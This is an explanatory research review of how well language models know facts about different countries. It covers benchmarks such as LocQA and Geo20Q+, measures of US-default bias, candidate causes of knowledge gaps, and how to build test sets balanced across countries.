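| Continent | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 341 | 58% |
| North America | 1,955 | 57% |
| Asia | 690 | 56% |
| South America | 198 | 55% |
| Australia | 66 | 55% |
| Europe | 4,288 | 51% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent. The order was similar for some of the newest models in the study. Qwen3.5-27B, which Alibaba released in 2026, answered 58 percent of the African questions correctly and 50 percent of the European ones.

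Mosolova and Seddah attribute much of this result to the choice of topics. Many of the African questions are about ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones cover French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. All 30 models correctly answered a question about the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but none correctly answered one about the colour of the label on Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer. A French quiz writer is likely to know far more obscure facts about France and Belgium than about Africa or India, and to use them in harder questions.

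The results therefore show that a difference of several points between continents can come entirely from the questions, not that models know more about Africa than about Europe. Higher scores for the West on other tests can have the same cause, unless the test makers asked the same questions about each country or matched the questions for difficulty.

### Newer models and the size of the gap

Tests published in late 2026 still show large gaps. *NaijaFacts* (2026) compares eight models' knowledge of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, using 100 questions about each country in every language it covers. The models include leading commercial models from the United States, Europe and China, and two small Llama models adapted to Nigerian languages. In English, the models' average accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the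 other two countries.

Nigeria also came last in every other language in the test, but the gap was not always so wide. When the questions were in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, the gap narrowed to about 15 to 17 points because accuracy fell by 22 to 24 points for Britain and America but by only 9 points for Nigeria. ListQA's scores for Africa and Asia, which also come from recent models, were low across all the model families and sizes that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested.

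These results don't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2023. NaijaFacts and TiEBe both report gaps in the share of correct answers, 30 and 41 points respectively, but they cover different countries and kinds of questions. WorldBench reports a gap of 0.145 in average relative error, which is a different measure. Measuring a trend requires giving the same questions to older and newer models.

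XNationQA allows a rough comparison of this kind between weaker and stronger models, although all of them are now old. The figures below give equal weight to the four topics, and then to the eight countries other than the United States:

| Model | United States | Other eight countries | Gap in points | Accuracy relative to the US | Error rate relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49% | 41% | 8 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
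| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 61% | 10 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 74% | 14 | 0.84 | 2.1 |

Whether the gap grew from Llama 2 to GPT-4 depends on how it is measured. With both models, accuracy on the other eight countries was about 85 percent of accuracy on the United States, but the absolute gap rose from 8 to 14 points. The error rate for the other countries was 1.2 times the U.S. rate with Llama 2 and 2.1 times with GPT-4, because GPT-4 made few mistakes about the United States. GPT-4 still made far fewer mistakes than Llama 2 about both the United States and the other countries.

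Guessing explains only part of the increase in the gap between countries from Llama 2 to GPT-4. Each question has four options, so a weak model gets many answers right by chance, which narrows the measured gap. If every wrong answer is a random guess, there is about one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. Removing the lucky guesses leaves gaps of 11 points for Llama 2, 13 for Llama 3 and 18 for GPT-4.

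The accuracy gap between the United States and other countries can't grow indefinitely, because once accuracy on the United States is close to 100 percent, any further progress on other countries reduces the gap in points. The ratio between their error rates can still rise. If accuracy went from 87 to 98 percent for the United States and from 74 to 92 percent for the others, the gap would shrink from 13 points to 6, but the error rate for the others would go from twice the United States rate to four times.

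Newer models also don't necessarily know much more about the past. In TiEBe, GPT-4.1 was 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o over the whole period, but only 2 points more accurate on events before 2023. Most of its lead came from more recent training data. A newer model can therefore score higher overall while knowing little more about a country's earlier history.

WorldBench would work well for measuring the trend, because its questions are the same for every country and the World Bank updates the answers. Researchers could test the 2023 models and current ones on the same statistics, with several example countries in the prompt and a fixed guess for comparison. Reporting the error for each country would show whether models improved most on the countries where the older ones did worst.

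## What models answer when the question names no country

The tests of statistics, events and leaders named the country or person in each question, so a wrong answer usually meant that the model couldn't recall the fact. But the right answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" depends on where the user lives. A model that answers "911" may also be able to recall the British and Japanese numbers. Its answer shows which country it defaults to, and researchers have to measure that default separately from gaps in recall.

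### Lacking a fact and defaulting to one country

Asking the same question with and without a country distinguishes a model that lacks a local fact from one that has it but defaults to another country's. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answers "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", the usual colour there. It has the Japanese fact but defaults to the American one. A model that answered "orange" both times would probably lack the Japanese fact.

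In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions that mostly offered an American answer and a local one, such as two first names. For Turkey, for example, they compared accuracy on an English question that began with a phrase like "I live in Turkey" with accuracy on the same question in Turkish with no country named. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points lower without the country. The largest gap was 68 points, for the small model Aya-8b in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 20 for the 70-billion version.

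This comparison changes the language as well as the context, so a model with weak Bengali would show a gap even if it had no American default. But the gap shrank sharply when the researchers put one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the question. One added word wouldn't improve a model's Bengali, so the American default probably explains much of the gap.

### LocQA

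*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test of defaults called LocQA. It has 44 questions about facts that vary by place, including the legal drinking age, the type of electric plug and the date of the constitution. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages without adding clues about the country. For example, the Hebrew version uses a general word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

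The annotators then found the right answer for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language. Spanish has 20 such countries, including the United States, while English and French have seven each and Hindi has only India. The rule leaves India and Nigeria out of the English list, although many people in both countries speak English. With 44 questions and 49 pairs of language and country, there are 2,156 local answers. A model answers each question only once per language, so it gives 528 replies.

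#### The measure of US bias

Mor-Lan and colleagues count how often a model's replies include the US answer, then subtract the overlap that they would expect by coincidence:

US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − share of local answers that match the US answer

The second term is needed because countries often share an answer. The drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so when a model answers "21" in Indonesian, the answer may not be based on the United States.

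The researchers calculated the bias for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results. Across 32 models, 50 percent of replies included the US answer and 26 percent included the local answer, so the average bias was 0.24. Each model's average ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

This doesn't mean that half the replies were wrong. A reply counts towards the 50 percent even if it also gives the right local answer, and that was the most common kind of US-centred reply:

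| Type of reply | Average share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the local answer and adds the US one | 17.5% | A Korean reply lists the phone codes of South Korea, the United States and Japan |
| Chooses a local answer that matches the US one over other local answers | 8.7% | A Spanish reply gives "911", which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
| Gives the US answer instead of a local one | 6.5% | A French reply gives the date of the US constitution |

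Only about one reply in 15 replaced the local answer entirely. A user in Seoul whose reply includes the local answer still learns the right code.

The measure can also show a US bias in a reply that has none. Suppose half the countries where a language is spoken share the US answer to a question. A reply that lists every local answer will include the US one, so the observed share for that question is 1 and the expected share is 0.5. The question then adds to the measured bias even if the reply never mentions the United States.

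Models that avoid answering get lower scores for US bias. The grading model found neither a local answer nor the US one in 18.2 percent of replies, ranging from 5 to 51 percent across models. US bias correlated at 0.80 with how often a model gave a recognisable answer. Leaving out replies with neither answer kept the models in a similar order, but a score near zero can still come partly from evasion.

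The bias also varied by topic. It was 0.30 for questions about government and infrastructure but 0.05 for law. Two of the three law questions, including one on whether it is illegal to carry pepper spray, have yes-or-no answers, and 54 percent of the local answers on law matched the US answer. The low figure may therefore reflect the format of the questions more than better knowledge of local law.

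#### Countries that share a language

A second measure, regional bias, compares countries within one language. It divides a country's share of the matches in a model's replies by the share expected from the local answers. A score above 1 means the model favours that country. For example, a country with 8 percent of the matches and an expected share of 5 percent scores 1.6.

In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In English, they favoured the United States. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa scored below 1, so the models weren't defaulting to Western countries in general.

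Mor-Lan and colleagues found that countries with more speakers of the language tended to score higher. The logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41 percent of the variation in scores, while the number itself explained 14 percent. On the logarithmic scale, a country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher. Mexico has about 12 times as many people as Honduras, which would put it about 0.2 ahead.

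Population had little to do with accuracy in WorldBench or TiEBe, where the questions named the country. Population therefore seems to have more effect on which country a model defaults to than on how accurately it answers questions about that country. However, Spanish accounts for 20 of the 45 country entries in the comparison, so the evidence comes largely from one language.

#### Base and instruction-tuned models

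Developers train a base model to continue text, then usually train it further to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen base models with their tuned versions. The prompts for both versions included three solved examples to demonstrate the format, using questions such as 2 + 2 that have the same answer in every country.

The tuned versions had a higher US bias in every model family, but they generally spread their answers more evenly among countries that share a language. They also gave more answers per question, and this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning encourages models to be helpful by listing several countries, and that the United States is usually one of them.

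Part of that correlation comes from the formula, because each extra answer is another chance to match the US one. The result is good evidence that tuned models mention US answers more often, but weaker evidence that they choose the United States over the user's own country. Researchers could test for that preference by counting only the first answer in each reply.

#### Naming the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models with more than 70 percent accuracy, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers concluded that the US default isn't just a fallback for missing facts.

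US answers can make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors even if it gives fewer of them. If a weak model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and a tenth of those errors are US answers, it gives four wrong US answers. A strong model that makes 10 errors in 100 answers, three of them US answers, gives only three. The finding shows that wrong US answers are harder to eliminate than other mistakes, not that better models make more of them.

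### Geo20Q+

A default can also affect the order in which a model considers possibilities. *The World According to LLMs* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tests this with the game of 20 Questions. One copy of a model asks questions to try to identify a person or thing, and a second copy, which has been given the name, answers "yes", "no" or "maybe".

The researchers called their set of entities Geo20Q+ and built it in four steps:

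1. For things, they collected English Wikipedia pages on landmarks, rivers, universities, animals, foods and similar topics, and kept up to 50 per country by page views. This gave 8,375 things.
2. For people, they used the database of notable people that Laouenan and colleagues compiled. They took the most viewed people in English Wikipedia until every country had at least 50, which gave 24,049.
3. To assign countries, they asked each model which country mentioned on the entity's Wikipedia page had the strongest link to it. They kept the 88 percent or so of entities on which all the models agreed.
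4. For the comparison of continents, they chose the 100 most viewed people and the 100 most viewed things from each of six continents, or 1,200 entities in total.

The third step removes people with ties to several countries, and it may also remove entities that the models know too little about to place. The fourth step gives each continent the same number of entities but doesn't balance countries within a continent or equalise fame across continents. Australia has far fewer people than Europe, so its hundredth most viewed person is probably much less famous than Europe's.

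The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They played each game with a limit of 20 questions and again with a limit of 150, which the researchers treated as unlimited. The average success rates were:

| Continent | People, 20 questions | People, 150 questions | Things, 20 questions | Things, 150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 45.0% | 78.8% | 9.0% | 34.3% |
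| Europe | 43.8% | 76.8% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| Asia | 26.5% | 72.8% | 8.0% | 43.0% |
| South America | 24.8% | 73.3% | 9.5% | 39.5% |
| Africa | 21.3% | 77.8% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Australia | 20.8% | 62.0% | 7.5% | 37.8% |

The models identified North Americans and Europeans about twice as often as people from most other continents when limited to 20 questions, but they identified Africans as often as Europeans when allowed 150. The models evidently had enough information to identify most of the Africans but needed more questions to do it. Successful games took an average of about 34 questions for Africans and 26 for Europeans.

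A game about A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a former president of India who also wrote poetry, illustrates one possible reason for the gap. After establishing that the person was a poet, the model asked whether he was American, British, French or Latin American, then asked about Asia, Japan and finally India. Finding the country took seven of the 20 questions allowed, when it would have taken one for an American poet. Lalai and colleagues didn't measure how common this order was, so one game can't show how much of the gap it explains.

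The results for things don't fit a Western default. The models did best on African things under both limits, and with 150 questions they did worst on North American things. Australia's last place for people doesn't fit either. Its entities are less famous, which may explain the result, but page views predicted success only weakly in the researchers' analysis.

Lalai and colleagues also had the models play in seven languages, and they report the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash with 150 questions in most detail. The language affected how often the model succeeded, but the model didn't consistently do better on regions where people speak that language. In English it identified 95 percent of the Asian people, compared with 89 percent in Hindi and 72 percent in Mandarin. For Asian things, its success rate was 53 percent in English and 15 percent in Hindi. Averaged over the seven languages, it identified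 78 percent of the Asian people, 77 percent of the Europeans and 71 percent of the North Americans.

### Whether the United States is a reasonable guess

Someone who asks for the emergency number in English may well be American. Anthropic reports that the United States accounts for 21.6 percent of the use of its chatbot Claude, more than any other country, with India second. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports that India has 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, second to the United States. On these figures, the United States is the best guess if a model has to assume one country. That guess would still be wrong for most Claude use, although the US share is probably higher among questions in English.

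A model doesn't have to assume one country when the question names none. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". With no further instructions, the American models used US rules in 29 percent of their English replies. In most of the others, they compared several countries or kept to general principles. When Wang and Suresh told all seven models to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the English replies used US rules. The models therefore have a strong default to US rules in English, but they often avoid relying on it when they can write a longer answer.

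An American answer is harder to defend as a guess about the user when the question isn't in English. Few people who ask for an emergency number in Korean or Hebrew want the American one, yet LocQA's average bias of 0.24 comes entirely from languages other than English. The 6.5 percent of replies that replaced the local answer are the clearest evidence against this defense, because they gave those users no usable answer.

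Wang and Suresh's results suggest that such replacement is also uncommon in Chinese. Whatever the instructions, the American and Chinese models, each taken as a group, used US rules in at most 6 percent of their Chinese replies and China's rules in 43 to 62 percent. When models default to China, a Chinese speaker who lives in Singapore or Canada still gets the wrong country's rules.

Models assume a US setting less often when they answer everyday questions, many of which have the same answer everywhere. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gave real English queries to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. About 9 percent of the replies focused on the US unprompted, rising to 13 percent with web search. *LUCid* (2026) tested queries that depend on location and found that in most replies, models assumed a Western setting instead of asking where the user was.

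A chatbot may also have an estimate of the user's location, which these tests leave out. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate location from the user's IP address to give local results. This would help a person in Toronto who asks about Canadian taxes, but not one who is about to move to France and asks about French taxes. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask which country the user means, or state at the start which country's rules the answer covers.

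## Why models know less about some countries

The best-supported explanation for recall gaps is that models recall facts better when their training text repeats them often, and text mentions some countries' people, places and events far more than others'. Frequency doesn't account for the whole pattern, however, and none of the main studies compares entities that differ only in country. Each possible cause makes a prediction that researchers can test:

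| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Frequency in text | Equally well-covered entities from different countries get similar scores |
| Failure to recall stored facts | Hints or extra reasoning narrow the gap |
| Language of the text | Models recall a country's facts better in that country's language |
| Shared names | Accuracy is lower for common names, whatever the country |
| Tokenisation (how a model splits words into pieces) | Accuracy is lower for names split into more pieces, even if they are equally frequent |

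### Frequency in text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the researchers reported a causal link as well as a correlation. Developers rarely publish their training text, so other researchers use substitutes for these counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) used Wikipedia page views for PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata, and found that models were unreliable on less popular entities.

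*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares the two usual measures of popularity, page views and the number of Wikipedia language editions. Across 557 Wikidata questions, the number of editions correlated at 0.502 with how often models answered correctly. For the 78 questions with data on English page views, page views correlated at 0.774. Squaring these correlations shows that editions explain about 25 percent of the variation in accuracy and page views about 60 percent.

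The two correlations come from different sets of questions, and with only 78 questions the true correlation for page views could be from about 0.67 to 0.85. But when Li included both measures in one analysis, the number of editions added almost nothing. He suggests that English page views are closer to the amount of English text about an entity.

Li also argues that a model needs to see the particular fact often, not just the entity. His evidence is that models recall the names of famous entities much better than their dates:

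| Language editions covering the entity | Questions | Names recalled | Years recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Models also recall some types of fact better than others. After adjusting for the number of editions, they recalled the founding years of academic journals 20 percentage points more often than expected, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. A country whose questions are mostly about when its towns were founded, like Colombia in SimpleQA, could score far below a country with a better mix of questions, even if models knew both countries equally well.

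A larger model can partly make up for a lack of text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the best-fitting formula was:

Quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀(P) + 0.46 × log₁₀(S) − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A topic with a tenth as much literature needs a model about twice as large to reach the same quality, because the ratio of the two coefficients, 0.46 / 1.48, is about 0.31, and 10^0.31 is about 2.

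The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. By the formula, a model would need to be roughly 30 times as large to close that gap through size alone.

Smith and colleagues used the number of academic works on a topic as a stand-in for the amount of training text. Model size explained 42 percent of the variation in quality, and the number of works explained another 18 percent. The researchers didn't compare countries, but if countries behave like topics, larger models should know more about poorly covered countries but still score lower on them than on well-covered ones until their scores approach the maximum.

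An entity's popularity also affects recall more in some models than in others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 entities into three popularity levels by the number of statements Wikidata has about them. GPT-5.4's recall was 34 percent at the lower two levels and 47 percent at the highest, while Llama 4 Scout's was about 9 percent at all three. A model that recalls very little about anything may show only a small gap between countries.

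### What frequency leaves unexplained

In the 20 Questions study, Lalai and colleagues tested whether popularity explained why models identified some entities more often than others. They measured popularity by page views and by how often each name appeared in Dolma, a public collection of text with about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They concluded that neither measure fully explained the differences between regions.

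In their results for people, popularity has a stronger effect than the published figures suggest. With a limit of 20 questions, the odds ratios for page views were only 1.002 to 1.003, but each ratio describes the effect of a 1 percent increase in page views. A tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6 to 2.0. Doubling the odds would raise a 25 percent chance of success to 40 percent.

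For landmarks, foods and other things, page views made almost no difference. The odds ratio was 1.000 for every model, so a tenfold increase in page views raised the odds by at most about 12 percent. Popularity therefore can't explain why the models did best on things from Africa.

These calculations don't include the entity's region, so they can't show how much of the gap between African and European people would remain if both were equally popular. Dolma also only approximates the tested models' training data.

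WorldBench's weak correlations with population and total GDP also seem to conflict with the frequency explanation, since large countries and economies presumably get more coverage. These correlations are less surprising if what matters is how often the particular fact is mentioned, because standard national statistics may appear in text about as often for small countries as for large ones. The stronger link with GDP in TiEBe, whose questions are about events in the news, fits this reading.

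*Remembering Unequally* (2025) shows that models reproduced the coauthor lists of highly cited researchers more often than those of less cited ones. The gap varied by region and field. It was large in engineering and economics, and much smaller in clinical medicine.

The amount of text that comes from a region is a poor guide to what models know about it. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues which found that less than 0.2 percent of the material in text, speech and video datasets came from South America, which has about 5 percent of the world's people. Yet most models in ListQA scored higher on South America than on any other region outside the United States, although those questions may have been easier. One likely reason for the high scores is that people elsewhere also write about Brazil and Argentina.

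### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To check whether the model could recall the fact without this help, they asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, they could ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

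For Gemini 3 Pro, they compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most viewed fifth:

| | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| All facts recalled (first row × second row) | 59.8% | 84.2% |

The overall gap between popular and rare facts is about 24 points. It would shrink by only 3 points if the model had stored as many rare facts as popular ones, but by 20 if it had recalled stored facts equally well in both groups. Letting the model reason before answering helped more with rare facts, and narrowed the difference in the second row from 21 points to about 12.

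Calderon and colleagues defined recall in a way that may exaggerate its role. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly, so one wrong answer was enough to make a stored fact a recall failure.

Calderon and colleagues didn't break down their results by country. If rare facts about Kenya behave like other rare facts, leading models have probably stored many of the ones they get wrong, and reasoning should narrow the gap between countries. Lalai and colleagues found something similar. Once models could ask 150 questions, they identified Africans as often as Europeans.

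Badhe and colleagues describe two other ways a model can fail to give a fact it has stored. Training that discourages false or unsafe answers may lead it to decline obscure questions, which would lower the scores of poorly covered countries most. Counting refusals separately for each country would show how large this effect is. Some settings for generating text also exclude unlikely words, which may include the right answer. Such settings can't explain the effects of popularity in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, because Li had the model choose the most likely word each time.

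### Language

A model may learn a fact from text in one language and fail to recall it in another. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rashed Al Shashai. Several models correctly gave his country as Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili.

The researchers wrote about 800 questions on cities, artists, politicians, festivals and other subjects from 13 countries. Each question asked which country the subject was from or located in. They translated every question into 13 languages, one associated with each country, and tested 14 models with public weights. Because the facts were the same in every language, differences in how obscure they are can't explain the result.

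They summarised the results with two scores, where h is the error rate in the country's own language and o is the error rate in the other languages, both as fractions:

Recall score = 3/2 × (1 / (h + o + 1) − 1/3)

Transfer score = 2 × (1 / (|h − o| + 1) − 1/2)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The recall score falls as errors increase, and the transfer score falls as the two error rates move apart. A model that gets everything wrong in every language has a perfect transfer score, so the two scores are useful only together.

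| Model | Errors in the country's own language | Errors in other languages | Recall score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2% | 16.5% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 25.8% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.7% | 66.0% | 0.25 | 0.52 |

All 14 models made fewer errors about a country when asked in its own language, but guessing could explain part of this advantage. A model that always answers "Thailand" when asked in Thai gets every question about Thailand right without recognising any of the people or places. The LocQA results show that models have default countries. Researchers could check for this kind of guessing by counting how often wrong answers name the country associated with the question's language.

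The 20 Questions games showed no such consistent advantage. In TiEBe, accuracy fell most in two local languages, Amharic and Tok Pisin. A local language can make local facts easier to recall, but models are less capable in languages with little training text.

In NaijaFacts, switching from English to Yoruba lowered the models' accuracy on Nigeria, Britain and the United States. The drop was about 13 to 15 points smaller for Nigeria than for the other two countries, but scores for Nigeria also started lower and so had less room to fall.

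### Shared names

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* controlled for the number of citations and found that models recognised computer scientists with common East Asian names 22.6 percent of the time, compared with 44.6 percent for those with distinctive names. One explanation is that when many people share a name, text about them gives the model conflicting information about who the name refers to.

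The comparison probably overstates the effect of names. Li's audit of 20 researchers found citation records that belonged to people with the same name in other fields. These errors make researchers with common names look more prominent than they are, so the adjustment for citations compares them with people who are better known. The sample also included the 59 researchers whom Li later removed because of shared names, so a model could accurately describe someone else with the same name and get no credit.

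The figures also compare types of name rather than countries, and many researchers with East Asian names work in the United States. Nor is the effect limited to East Asian names. In Li's example, only 57 percent of the models recognised Eric Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher with about 15,000 citations who shares his name with a film director.

Shared city names can also lower scores for the United States. In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the country of about 4,900 cities with more than 100,000 people. The United States had more cities with shared names than any other country, and models often placed American cities in Europe because they shared names with cities such as Paris, Rome or Athens.

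### Tokenisation

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The tokeniser usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. The vocabulary of BERT, an early Google model, includes London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Badhe and colleagues suggest that splitting makes rare names harder to learn.

Decoupes and colleagues measured what percentage of city names each vocabulary contained whole. Their results can be compared with how often the models named the right country:

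| | North America | Europe | Africa | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, names kept whole | 33.8% | 22.9% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| BERT, right country | 21.3% | 37.2% | 19.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, names kept whole | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, right country | 78.4% | 70.5% | 70.6% | 81.4% |

Splitting city names is probably not the main cause of the gaps. If it were, BERT should have done badly on Asian cities, but it did better on them than on European or North American ones. Llama 3 splits nearly every city name on every continent, yet it named the right country for most of them. Decoupes and colleagues describe Africa as the continent models know least, but Llama 3 did equally well on Africa and Europe, and GPT-3.5 did 10 points better on Africa than on Europe.

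This is evidence against a large effect of tokenisation, but other factors also affect the scores. Many large Asian cities are in China or India, which makes the country easier to guess, and shared names lower the North American scores. Decoupes and colleagues also warn that the share of whole names isn't a useful measure of training data for models that generate text, such as Llama, because the few city names in those vocabularies are mostly also common words, such as Bath.

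Tokenisation is also hard to separate from frequency, because a tokeniser's vocabulary is based on how often words and parts of words appear in text. A better test would compare equally frequent names that the tokeniser splits into different numbers of pieces.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes with pairs of entities that are alike in everything except their country. For example, they could compare Kenyan and American people as follows:

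1. Choose one type of fact, such as year of birth.
2. Pair each Kenyan with an American who has the same occupation, was born in the same period and has a similar number of page views, averaged over several years so that one news story doesn't distort the match.
3. Keep only pairs in which both names are unique and have a similar number of pieces.
4. Ask about both people in English and Swahili, with and without reasoning, and count refusals separately.

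If the gap disappears in these pairs, the factors used for matching can account for it. Researchers could then relax one condition at a time to see how much each contributes. For instance, letting only page views differ would show the effect of popularity. If a gap remains in English but closes in Swahili, language is a likely cause. If it closes when the models reason first, they had probably stored the facts but couldn't recall them directly.

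If models answer about 60 percent of the questions correctly, the test would need roughly 380 pairs of people, one from each country, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap. Detecting a 5-point gap would require about 1,500 pairs, so researchers would probably have to combine several less-covered countries.

Page views are also an imperfect measure of how often training text mentions a person, since two people with equally popular articles may not be mentioned equally often elsewhere. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and counting the documents that state each fact.

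Matching people by page views would leave out the most famous Americans, because no Kenyans have as many. The result would show whether a person's country matters at a given level of popularity, but not how large a gap users encounter.

Existing datasets contain most of what this comparison needs. WorldBench covers the same facts for every country, but the countries themselves can't be matched on popularity. The facts used by Calderon and colleagues have page views and separate tests of storage and recall, so labeling each fact with a country would allow a rough comparison. Li's Wikidata questions measure recall directly, but he had page views for only 78 of them and set no country quotas.

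Geo20Q+ comes closest, because it lists thousands of people with a country and page views for each. However, it tests models with a guessing game, and success in that isn't the same as recalling a fact. Its source for people, the database by Laouenan and colleagues, also records dates of birth, so researchers could match people from that list and ask for their birth years without collecting a new set of entities.

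## How to build a set of entities balanced across countries

A benchmark is balanced if each country's share of the questions matches a target distribution, which depends on what the score is meant to measure. A test with as many questions about France as about India is balanced if the score is meant to measure knowledge of a typical country, but heavily skewed if it is meant to measure knowledge of what a typical person might ask about. Benchmark makers therefore need to choose a target before they choose entities. Even when every country has the right number of questions, those about some countries can be harder than those about others.

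### Choosing the target

Using the same number of entities from each country works well for a score that describes how evenly a model knows the world. Each country's result is equally precise, and a developer can't raise the overall score much by improving on one country alone. But Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, and the score depends on which territories the test's maker treats as countries.

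Allocating questions by population gives every person the same weight. India and China together get more than a third of the questions, while a country of 5 million people gets less than one in a thousand, so the test provides almost no information about most countries.

A developer who wants to predict how often its own customers will get a right answer can set each country's share of the questions by its share of expected users. On Anthropic's usage figures, the United States would get 21.6 percent of a test for Claude. However, people have less reason to use a model that knows little about their country, so the test would include few questions about that country and the gap would stay hidden. Users also ask about countries other than their own, so a sample of real queries would be a better guide than a count of users.

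The easiest option is to set each country's share of entities by how much documentation is available, because the test maker can draw entities at random from a source such as Wikidata. The score measures how much of the recorded material a model has learned. But the test has the same skew as its source. If it were drawn from Wikidata's citizenship statements, it would have almost as many questions about Norwegian citizens as about Indonesian citizens, although Indonesia has about fifty times Norway's population.

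The following example divides 1,000 questions among four countries, using rounded populations. The standard errors are for a model that answers about half the questions correctly.

| Country | Population (millions) | Equal shares | Standard error (points) | Population shares | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 250 | 3.2 | 163 | 3.9 |
| France | 68 | 250 | 3.2 | 33 | 8.7 |
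| India | 1,450 | 250 | 3.2 | 694 | 1.9 |
| Nigeria | 230 | 250 | 3.2 | 110 | 4.8 |

Suppose a model's accuracy is 70 percent on the United States, 65 on France, 50 on India and 40 on Nigeria. Its overall score is about 56 percent if each country gets an equal share of the questions, and 53 percent if the shares are proportional to population. With only 33 questions about France, its measured accuracy there could be 17 points too high or too low.

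Test makers can collect questions in one set of proportions and score them in another. They could write 250 questions for each of the four countries and weight the results by population. The standard error of the population-weighted score would rise from 1.6 points to 2.3, but the standard error for France would fall from 8.7 to 3.2. The same answers would also give a country average. For a test that reports results by country, this is usually the better use of 1,000 questions.

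### Why the choice matters to developers and readers

Kraft and colleagues argue that skewed benchmarks make models worse for the people the benchmarks leave out. High scores on popular benchmarks bring researchers visibility and credibility, so developers have a reason to optimise for those benchmarks. If a benchmark hardly covers a region, improving a model's knowledge of that region barely raises its score, and progress benefits what they call "a privileged few".

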